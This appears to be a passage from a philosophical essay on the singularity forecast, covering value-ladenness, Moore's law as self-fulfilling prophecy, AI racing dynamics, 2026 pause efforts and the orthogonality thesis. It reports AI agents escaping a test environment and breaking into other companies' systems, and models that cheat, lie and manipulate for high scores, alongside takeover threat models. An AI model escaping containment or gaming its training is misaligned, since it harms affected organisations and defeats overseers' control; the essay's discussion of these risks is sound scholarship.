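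The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Thorstad is discussing what to believe and Chalmers is discussing what to do. In a footnote, *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, meaning its probability before we consider the evidence. Suppose some new evidence is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. This would raise a prior of 1% to about 9%, but a prior of 20% to about 71%. A claim with a lower prior therefore needs stronger evidence to reach the same probability, however good or bad the outcome would be. An event can be extraordinarily important without being improbable.

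Criminal courts demand more proof than civil courts because convicting an innocent person is so serious, which is Rudner's kind of reasoning. Someone who asks for overwhelming evidence of an intelligence explosion because preparing for one would be expensive is making a value judgement, and so is someone who asks for very little because extinction would be terrible. Thorstad's demand doesn't rest on such a judgement, but it does depend on the choice of prior. The prior will be low if we compare the hypothesis with other predictions of growth over many orders of magnitude, and much higher if we compare it with predictions that machines will overtake people at one more skill. Neither comparison is a moral judgement, though a person's hopes or fears might make one of them seem more natural.

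Someone could therefore give the hypothesis a 2% chance, as Thorstad's argument might suggest, and still follow Chalmers's advice, because thinking about the problem takes few resources. Large spending is harder to justify. Thorstad points out that belief in the singularity has helped to move charitable donations from global health to preventing disasters caused by AI. If the hypothesis is false, some people may have gone without medical treatment as a result. The argument for spending is that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, and the same reasoning would apply to many other imaginable disasters.

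*Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* argues that nobody can escape the problem by declining to predict, since choosing not to fund AI safety research suggests a belief that AI is not near. This is only partly right, because a donor might expect AI soon but think the research is useless, or care more about malaria. But doing nothing is still a choice with consequences, as it is with climate change.

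### Is the real disagreement about history?

Fisher and Severini ask why people disagree about whether AI will transform society at all, leaving aside whether AI will be good or bad. They conclude that the disagreement is mostly subjective and philosophical, and concerns the history of technology more than the technology itself.

They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt that AI can or will do so. Both positions come in a strong and a weak form.

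| | Transformationalists | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The transformation is inevitable: Vinge in 1983, Kurzweil, Altman | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead: the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu |
| Weak | The transformation is likely but uncertain: Bostrom | Long-range prediction is possible, but the transformationalists use the wrong curve: Modis |

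Fisher and Severini suspect that the weak transformationalists depend on the strong ones more than they realise. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the polls' creators, and many may have taken their expectations from Vinge and Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini are equally critical of the weak sceptics. Modis predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. An S-curve must have a ceiling, so anyone who fits one to history has assumed that growth will stop.

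According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions that science can't settle with proof. Can there be intelligence without biology, and could we recognise it? What time span is suitable for predicting technology? And will growth be exponential, steady or stagnant? Transformationalists have the heavier burden of argument because they need a favourable answer to all three, and strong transformationalists need to be certain of each. Fisher and Severini think this takes something closer to faith in technology than to science. They recommend that governments also consult historians, philosophers and political theorists, partly because believing AGI is inevitable can create a race to build it.

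Their paper dates from January 2025, and the measurements of 2026 have changed the position on each question.

Fisher and Severini ask whether machines can really reason, comprehend, and tell relevant information from irrelevant. They also cite Acemoglu's argument that systems trained on human behaviour will not do better than humans. AI has since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, and it is sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Chalmers argued that the forecast depends only on what AI can do, so it doesn't require settling the philosophical debate over whether this is true intelligence.

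The second question matters much less now because forecasts cover shorter periods. Kurzweil started with the history of the universe, but forecasters now extend a few years of data by a year or two. Acemoglu refused to look more than ten years ahead, and many current forecasts fall well within that limit. A short forecast can still be wrong, but forecasters don't need a theory of history to make or check one.

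The third question remains open, though researchers can now study it with data. Fisher and Severini say that a singularity requires innovations to grow faster than bottlenecks. This condition is much like the threshold in the growth models, and recent estimates for AI software fall on both sides of that threshold. Fisher and Severini also report that research productivity may be halving every 13 years, which they treat as evidence against the transformationalists. But the history of computer chips shows that falling productivity doesn't settle the question. A forecast of growth over many orders of magnitude still relies on judgement because it goes far beyond any data.

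Such a judgement is subjective, but it is not a value judgement. Someone who thinks that trends usually last longer than experts expect has a belief about the world, which may be true or false and doesn't imply that anything is good. Fisher and Severini show that technical knowledge was not enough to settle the forecast in 2025, but they do not show that the forecast depends on what people want.

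### Do climate and economic forecasts have the same problem?

Climate scientists have an advantage over AI forecasters because they can state their main result in degrees. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. "Warming" describes a change without evaluating it, unlike the thick concept "dangerous warming". Inductive risk remains, because an engineer building a sea wall and a farmer choosing a crop need different levels of confidence, but both can start from the same published range. Climate forecasts also depend on future emissions, so scientists publish separate results for different scenarios. Forecasters who say what will happen if AI automates all AI research are also making a conditional forecast.

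Economic forecasts are a closer match. Alexandrova names unemployment, inflation and growth among the concepts that are partly normative. The usual unemployment rate counts people without work only if they are available and have looked for a job recently. In a town where 95 people have jobs, five are looking and another five have given up looking, the official rate is 5%, but it would be about 9.5% if it included those who have given up. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them depends partly on whose lack of work we think matters. But once statisticians fix the definition, people with different politics can make the same forecast and check it against the same number.

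AI forecasters can do the same with tasks, doubling times and returns to research. They can replace "improvement", which implies approval, with a named quantity, and let the people who have to act weigh the consequences of error. They still have to choose which quantities are worth forecasting and how to treat doubtful cases, as climate scientists and economists do. But economists mostly agree on what they are predicting, whereas AI forecasters have no agreed definition of AGI or superintelligence. Two of them can therefore agree on the facts and still give very different probabilities.

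## Does predicting the singularity help to bring it about?

Predicting the singularity can change the chance that it happens, because a new technology arrives only if people fund and build it, and those people read forecasts. A forecaster who persuades investors that superintelligence is five years away may attract the money that makes it happen, or may alarm governments into preventing it. A forecast whose publication changes the chance that it comes true is called a performative prediction, unlike an eclipse forecast, which astronomers can make centuries ahead partly because publishing it cannot change the Moon's orbit.

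The sociologist Robert Merton's classic example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, from 1948, is a run on a bank. A false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, the depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. In the Greek legend, a father abandons his baby son, Oedipus, to escape a prophecy that the son will kill him. Oedipus grows up and kills the man without knowing that he is his father.

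More than one forecast of this kind can be accurate. Suppose the real chance of superintelligence within ten years is 5% if most investors put it below 30%, because they then invest little, and 80% if most put it above 30%, because they then invest heavily. A forecast of either 5% or 80% would be right if it were widely believed. A forecaster with a large audience would help choose between these two futures, and values could affect the choice without making either number wrong. An accurate forecast would also not show that the outcome had been inevitable.

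### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the usual example of a technological forecast that fulfilled itself. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls the revised prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore came to think that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry", according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

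In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains how that could work. Making chips takes many steps, and different companies supply the machines and materials for each one. A company developing equipment for a future generation of chips needs to know that everything else will be ready at the same time, but its suppliers and rivals keep much of their work secret. A shared target solves this problem. Executives then feel bound to keep up because they believe everyone else will. Mody contrasts this with the view of Kevin Kelly, who thinks the materials themselves determine the pace and people can do little to change it.

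Evidence suggests that Intel promoted the target deliberately. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), by the historian Christophe Lécuyer, describes Moore's law as a tool for speeding up innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Because Intel depended on other companies to develop the materials and equipment it needed, Moore and his closest associates publicised the law throughout the industry and set up technology roadmaps that laid out the direction and pace of future work.

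The evidence that Moore's law drove the industry is weaker for the early decades. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, shows that the law looks accurate partly because people kept revising it. The doubling time went from one year to two, and for memory chips between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s it was about 26 months. Moore's graph also left out the years 1965 to 1968, when no chip came close to the limit he was plotting. Moore told Mollick he didn't think anybody was planning their business around the 1975 version. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, goes further, denying that the law was ever valid or drove the industry. He attributes the rapid progress to the unusual economic conditions in which chip makers worked.

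Mollick attributes the steady pace after 1980 to competition from Japan. American companies were late with one generation of memory chips because they were trying out techniques meant for the next. In earlier years the whole generation would have come out late, but this time Japanese companies, which had upgraded their older designs, reached the market almost two years ahead and took control of it. After that, no manufacturer could risk falling behind. That pressure would have made companies hurry even if nobody had heard of Moore's forecast.

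The best evidence that predicting technical progress can help bring it about comes from the 1990s. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) reports that a new generation of chip manufacturing technology had appeared about every three years since the 1970s. An American research consortium then sponsored a roadmap intended to shorten the cycle, and from the mid-1990s new generations appeared every two years. Each generation doubled the number of transistors that fit in a given area, so ten years of progress would multiply the density by about 10 at the old pace and by 32 at the new one.

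Flamm is right to say only that the coordination "apparently" succeeded, because rivalry may explain part of the acceleration. By 1991 Intel was three years behind the memory makers in manufacturing technology, and it moved to a two-year cycle to catch up. The roadmap was also as much a plan as a forecast, since companies wrote it to change the pace and then spent money on carrying it out. The history of chips is therefore fairly good evidence that a shared plan can speed up a technology, but poor evidence that a prediction alone can. The plan could not overcome every obstacle either, and the two-year cycle ended in 2014 even though chip makers still had strong commercial reasons to continue it.

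### Will somebody always build it?

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote in 1993. He thought rivalry would be enough to bring it about, without a shared plan. Even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, he argued, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought that any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman mind would make it less capable than an unrestrained one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. Fisher and Severini call this mechanism the "competition explosion" and think it belongs beside the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion.

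A simple game shows which assumptions the argument depends on. Two companies each decide whether to race or hold back. Racing lowers a company's payoff by 2, counting both money and added danger. A company that races alone gains a decisive lead worth L, and its rival loses L. If both race, neither gets the lead. The table gives one company's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
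| Company holds back | 0 | −L |
| Company races | L − 2 | −2 |

Whatever its rival does, each company does better by holding back if L is 1 and by racing if L is 5. When L is 5, both therefore race and each ends up with −2, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, to which Axios compares the situation of AI labs in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

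The companies act on the value of L that they believe in, so if they think a lead is worth 5 when it is really worth 1, they will race anyway. The race then speeds up AI. This rapid progress shows that AI can advance quickly but not that being first would be decisive, even though it seems to confirm the forecast that started the race. Fisher and Severini conclude that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

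Changing the payoffs can break the loop in the model. If L is 5, a penalty of more than 3 for racing makes holding back the better choice in every case. Vinge in effect makes the political assumption that nobody could impose such a penalty on everyone able to build the machines.

Scientists have sometimes agreed to slow down together. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, at a conference at Asilomar, in California, they agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a new effort, named after that meeting, to bring AI laboratories together with governments and weapons experts. The precedent is encouraging, but the halt was short, few companies had money at stake, and genetic engineering went ahead.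 The episode is evidence that competitors can pause, but not that they could give up a powerful technology for good.

### A forecast with an exception for choice

The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion concludes that one will happen unless a defeater, such as a ban on the research, prevents it. Chalmers adds that we can't rule out defeaters by considering artificial intelligence alone. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) therefore reads him as saying that superintelligence is likely but not quite inevitable.

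Vinge's conclusion follows from Chalmers's only if somebody will always be willing and able to continue. If a worldwide ban held for centuries, Vinge would have been wrong, but Chalmers's argument could still be sound. People can easily overlook this difference when they quote probabilities. Someone who sees a 60% chance that nobody will prevent superintelligence, and an 80% chance that it will arrive if nobody prevents it, should put the chance of both at only 48%.

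Vinge's premise is still stronger than it may look, because a ban has to work everywhere and keep working. Suppose ten companies or governments could build superintelligence, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of breaking the ban. The chance that all ten comply for 20 years is 0.98^200, or a little under 2%. If inspections cut each one's chance of breaking the ban to 0.1% a year, the chance that it lasts 20 years rises to about 82%. Whether the singularity is avoidable could therefore depend on how well inspectors can detect secret training runs.

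### Popper and Nordmann on predicting the future

Popper makes a more general argument against claims of inevitability in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argues that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could say today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history.

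Popper's argument works well against Kurzweil's idea of destiny, but it doesn't rule out every forecast of technical progress. People can often predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution, as Moore did when he forecast the size of future chips without designing them. Popper also made an exception for predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, which he thought economists could legitimately make and test. Chalmers's argument has this conditional form, and so do recent forecasts of what would follow if AI automated all AI research. Popper's argument still applies to these forecasts, because whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how hard the next ideas will be to find, and researchers can't measure the difficulty of ideas that nobody has had.

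The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann distrusts even conditional forecasts. His *If and Then* (2007), a critique of writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, describes a common pattern of argument. A writer begins with a mere possibility, such as "if engineers could connect brains directly to computers", and continues with a consequence that needs attention now. Readers then worry about the consequence as if the possibility were already settled. Nordmann objects that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that imagined technologies draw it away from real ones.

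People can easily drop the "if" in the same way when they discuss the singularity. "If AI automates research, progress may run away" soon becomes "we must win the race to automate research". Even a cautious forecast can therefore add to the competition that Vinge described. But Nordmann's objection is weaker when there is evidence for the "if". Human enhancement was largely speculation in 2007, whereas AI systems now do a measurable share of AI research. The claim that automation would lead to runaway growth is still speculative.

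People who forecast in order to prepare can reply that they don't assume the singularity will happen, just as a family can insure its house without believing that it will burn down. Chalmers studies the singularity because he thinks people may be able to influence the outcome. Some forecasters hope that their prediction will lead people to prevent what it describes. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed an open letter in favour of a moratorium on superintelligence. If a moratorium succeeded, the forecast behind it would have helped to prevent the event, and sceptics might say afterwards that there had never been any danger.

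The difficulty with this reply is that a warning can also make governments want superintelligence, because anyone who convinces them that it could threaten the world also tells them how powerful its owner might be. A prediction of certain doom could do harm in another way, by persuading people that safety research is pointless. The forecaster's intentions don't determine which of these effects is largest.

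### Slowing down in 2026

In 2026, the companies leading the race started to discuss slowing it, which has begun to test some of this. In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Scientific American reported that the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development.

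On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios. So a leading company can stop, at least briefly, in the middle of a race. But OpenAI was responding to an accident, which doesn't show that a company would give up an advantage because of a forecast.

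The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, had signed it. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they did not ask anybody to slow down yet.

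According to The Decoder, the letter's key sentence concerns the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore accept Vinge's description of competition but reject his conclusion, because they think governments could change the incentives. The forecast that automated research is near gives companies a reason to hurry, but it also led over a thousand of their employees to ask for a way to slow down.

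Amodei went further on November 30, announcing that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He also proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is close to Vinge's argument, though Amodei makes it while asking for a slowdown.

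Nobody can measure how much the delay achieved, because we can't observe the same winter without it. According to WPXI, Amodei called six weeks substantial because the American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But a company can lose much of its lead while its rivals continue and the field as a whole hardly slows, as Vinge would have expected. The delay's value also depends partly on how Anthropic uses the time, for example to make its model harder to steal.

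Outsiders can't verify the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. But the blogger believes that something was postponed, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October securities filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Secrecy matters here because, in the prisoner's dilemma, a company has little reason to match a rival's restraint if it can't observe it.

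Competition may not always push towards speed. Amodei says that when new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic also induces others to race by racing to superintelligence itself. Investors did not obviously punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

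None of this comes close to settling whether the singularity is inevitable. Vinge's claim covers everyone who could build superintelligence, over decades, so one company's six-week delay can't confirm or refute it. A rule that binds all the leading companies would be a harder test. Amodei has proposed one that would make each of them wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Even if Congress passed it, Chinese developers would be free to continue, and the outcome would depend on whether the American and Chinese governments could agree on limits and check each other's compliance.

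## Can the prediction be accepted without the hopes?

A forecast alone cannot establish that the outcome will be good. David Hume identified a similar problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he complained that writers on morality move from describing how things are to telling readers how things ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought".

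Suppose someone argues that an intelligence explosion will end all disease and will therefore be good. The conclusion follows only if ending disease is good and nothing else about the explosion will be bad enough to outweigh it. Almost everyone accepts the first premise, but the second depends on further forecasts and on how much a person cares about each outcome.

The logician Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that, strictly speaking, some conclusions containing "ought" follow from plain facts. For example, if machines will outthink people by 2040, it follows that either machines will outthink people by 2040 or everyone ought to welcome them. But this doesn't help an enthusiast, because the first half of the conclusion alone makes it true, so the argument gives no reason to welcome the machines.

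Different values can lead to opposite judgments of the same event. Chalmers distinguishes how good a future would be for a person and those they care about from how good it would be from a neutral standpoint. He considers a future in which machines replace humans entirely. This would plausibly be bad for us, but if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity, there is a case for calling it good from the neutral standpoint.

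### Does greater intelligence bring better values?

Hopes for the singularity would be easier to defend if more intelligent beings reliably had better values. The forecast of superintelligence would then be a reason to expect the machines to behave well, and nobody would need a separate argument that people can control them.

Chalmers takes from Hume the view that a machine could have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. He contrasts this with a view he takes from Immanuel Kant, that some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being would also be fully moral. On the Kantian view, if rationality rises with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) counts the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer among those who hope that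 the ability to reason may lead to moral insight.

Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain. He doubts the Kantian argument partly because Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality. A machine could then be brilliant at physics and persuasion without being rational in Kant's sense. Intelligence might also influence a machine's values without improving them.

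Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the Humean side its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where almost every point represents a possible mind. One such mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system without enough memory for a complicated goal, or an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid and so might not remain intelligent for long.

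The thesis does not require Hume to be right. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine might be superb at achieving its goals but lack the ability to grasp those facts. This is the best objection to relying on Kant, because the machine's power would come from its skill at planning, and even if Kantians are right about rationality, they have not shown that such skill makes anyone moral.

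The best objection to Bostrom is that "superintelligence" is supposed to mean more than skill at planning. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) examines the standard argument that AI threatens human existence. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is coming and would be beyond human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise is about general intelligence, which includes thinking about which goals are worth having along with everything else people can do with their minds, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which covers only the pursuit of a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the argument is invalid, and if it means the same thing in both, they think at least one premise is false. They imagine a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, and ask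 why it could work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent but not that killing people is bad.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could certainly consider the idea. But intelligence also involves rejecting what is false, so a cleverer machine would be less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means only "fewer games won" to the machine, it would be wrong to conclude that killing people is bad. Similarly, if someone asks a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips whether it should protect ecosystems instead, the only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Häggström admits that his reply is a little circular, since it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a fixed goal of this kind.

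Häggström then says that superintelligence would make a machine moral only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. He calls the combination a "tall order" but doesn't rule it out, and he concludes that this possibility lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

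Even if all three were true, the hopes might not be fulfilled. Suppose the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom discussed this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and suggested a compromise in which the machines convert the rest of the accessible universe but leave the Milky Way for us. A morality explosion might therefore be good from the neutral standpoint but catastrophic for everyone now hoping for a singularity.

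Another objection to the orthogonality thesis is that it concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending the possibility of hostile machines and then treating them as likely. The distinction matters because nobody would ever try to build most of the minds on Bostrom's graph. But it doesn't justify the hope that good values come automatically. If both good and bad values are possible, a machine's values depend on how engineers build it.

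*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. In living things the two evolved together, since both serve survival and growth, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that minds in nature have arbitrary goals. But values that evolved to help an organism survive need not be good for anyone else. A wasp that lays its eggs in a living caterpillar also has values that evolved alongside its abilities.

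In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is some evidence from real systems against the simple idea that behaviour improves as intelligence rises. A Kantian could reply that the models are not yet rational enough, but then the hope depends on machines that do not exist.

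A machine might also change its goals for reasons unrelated to morality. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and offers a mountain of paperclips if it does. The machine rewrites its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, uses cases like this to refute a strong version of the thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal in any environment. It does not refute the weaker version, which holds that each combination can exist in some environment. The refutation should not reassure enthusiasts much, since the same sort of threat could lead a kind machine to adopt cruel goals.

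### Who expects it, and who wants it?

The forecast and the hope are separate beliefs, since several writers hold only one of them. Ted Chu, a former chief economist of General Motors, writes in *What Is the Singularity?* (Chu, 2014) that he doubts the singularity as Vinge defines it is "even remotely close", but calls the posthuman future highly desirable. Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two and thinks we should probably slow down now. The computer scientist Cal Newport gives his view in the title of *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport).

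| | Welcomes a radical transformation | Does not welcome it, at least for now |
|---|---|---|
| Expects an intelligence explosion, or something close to one | Kurzweil: people will live as long as they want and gain power over their fates | Yudkowsky: building superintelligence with present methods would probably kill everyone. Christiano: people should probably slow down until they can control the risk |
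| Doubts that it is coming soon, or at all | Chu: making the posthuman future happen "should be our mission" | Newport: superintelligence is a fairy tale, and the attempt to build it may do harm |

Some of these positions fit the table only roughly. Chu doubts that the future will ever be incomprehensible to us, but he accepts that intelligence will keep growing fast and says an "explosion" in that sense would be nothing new. Christiano objects to the present pace and methods, and might welcome the same machines in a safer world. Newport does not object to ordinary progress in AI. A handful of writers is enough to show that all four combinations are possible, but not how common each one is.

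In his reply to 26 papers about his argument, Chalmers sorted most of the authors by whether they expected a singularity, which he could do without knowing whether they wanted one. He counted about four who fully endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven who leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three mild sceptics and about seven complete sceptics.

Sometimes the same text produces both hope and dread. The programmer Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* in 2000 that he became alarmed about intelligent machines in 1998, when he met Kurzweil and read part of his forthcoming book. Joy took the forecasts seriously and concluded that people should give up some kinds of research.

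At Anthropic, people who expect superintelligence and fear it are helping to build it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising advanced AI, said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. These employees may still have hopes. Some may think the benefits justify the risk, or that someone else would build the machines less carefully. But their forecast is hard to explain as simply an expression of hope.

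The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has changed his forecast for AI twice, but his opinion of a future that AI dominates seems to have stayed much the same. He describes the changes in *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2026). At first he was very worried about AI and wrote about how to prevent an "inhuman future". After GPT-4 came out he became more sceptical, because he found the models bad at writing and thinking. In the summer of 2026, after AI solved several famous mathematical problems and some agents broke into computers, he became alarmed again and urged voters to take control from the companies.

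### Why Good and Yudkowsky changed their minds

The two best-known changes of heart went the other way. Good and Yudkowsky kept the forecast and stopped welcoming the event.

Good began his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good returned to that sentence in an autobiographical note in 1998. Good explained that he had written it during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that competition between nations would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and compared humanity to lemmings.

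Good's values seem to have hardly changed between 1965 and 1998. He still wanted humanity to survive, and he still expected ultraintelligent machines to be built. But he changed his forecast of what the machines would do to people. In 1965 he thought they would save us from other dangers, and by 1998 he thought they were the main danger.

Yudkowsky's change of mind was more directly about intelligence and values. As a teenager in 1996, he wanted to reach the singularity as quickly as possible. In essays he published in 2008, he recalled having reasoned that if there is a true morality, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it, and if there isn't, nothing of value could be lost. The first half of this argument is close to the view Chalmers takes from Kant. Yudkowsky gave up the argument after he decided that a machine's goals would come from its design, so a superintelligence with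 the wrong goals would pursue them very effectively and have no reason to correct them. He first turned to designing a friendly machine, and later came to believe that nobody was close to solving that problem. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky stopped endorsing his forecast date of 2021 and the argument from trends in computer hardware. But he still expected machines that could improve themselves to become far more intelligent than people. If that expectation had depended on his hope, it should have weakened when the hope disappeared.

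These two cases are good evidence that people can accept the forecast without the hope. They also show that evaluations of the singularity usually include further forecasts. Someone who says "the singularity will be wonderful" is both predicting how the machines will behave and judging the result, and evidence can count against that prediction.

### Did the hopes disappear with the word?

Some researchers tried to separate the forecast from the hopes by changing the vocabulary. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because he thought people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired techno-utopian connotations, most of which were irrelevant to his argument. He used more specific terms instead, such as "intelligence explosion".

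The Singularity Institute had partly made this change already. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), by the institute's director and a colleague, discusses "an intelligence explosion or 'technological singularity'", with the older term in quotation marks. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, partly for commercial reasons. It had just sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a company that Kurzweil had co-founded, and it agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. The new name also better described its work, which now concentrated on research into the safety of advanced AI.

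Bostrom still expresses such hopes after dropping the word "singularity". In the same book, he imagines that the galaxy set aside for us could contain "wonderful civilizations" lasting billions of years, in which humans and animals might develop into "beatific posthuman spirits". The passage resembles Kurzweil's writing, but Bostrom offers it as part of a proposal about what people might choose, and his argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on it.

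*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse for Forethought (2025), treats hopes in a similar way. They think there is a serious chance that AI will become far smarter than humans within a decade, and that it could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This could mean much longer healthy lives and enough wealth to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. Most of the paper, though, is about what could go wrong, such as new weapons or a small group using AI to seize power.

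In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse take up some of Kurzweil's themes but treat them as problems to solve. Kurzweil wrote that intelligence would fill the universe, and he looked forward to digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a race to grab resources in space, want rules for sharing them, and ask what rights digital minds should have. They also argue that some decisions will come too early to be left to superintelligence, so they reject the common belief that everything depends on whether engineers can make AI do what people want. That belief contains its own hope, that success would let us hand every remaining problem to superintelligence.

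So the hopes survived the change of name, but readers can now separate them more easily from the forecast. A reader who disputes the billionaire's lifestyle can ignore that paragraph and still assess the argument about the pace of research. This was harder with Kurzweil's book because he mixed the hopes and the forecast in his definitions.

### Should the concept have values in it?

Chu thinks it is a mistake to separate the prediction from the hopes. He has mixed feelings about "singularity" as a slogan for transhumanism, because it makes most people imagine technology overwhelming them and gives them nothing to aim for. He argues that science is not free of values and that the concept of the singularity shouldn't be either. He writes that we should move on from its "neutral" and technological character because "we need a weapon, but a flag is more important".

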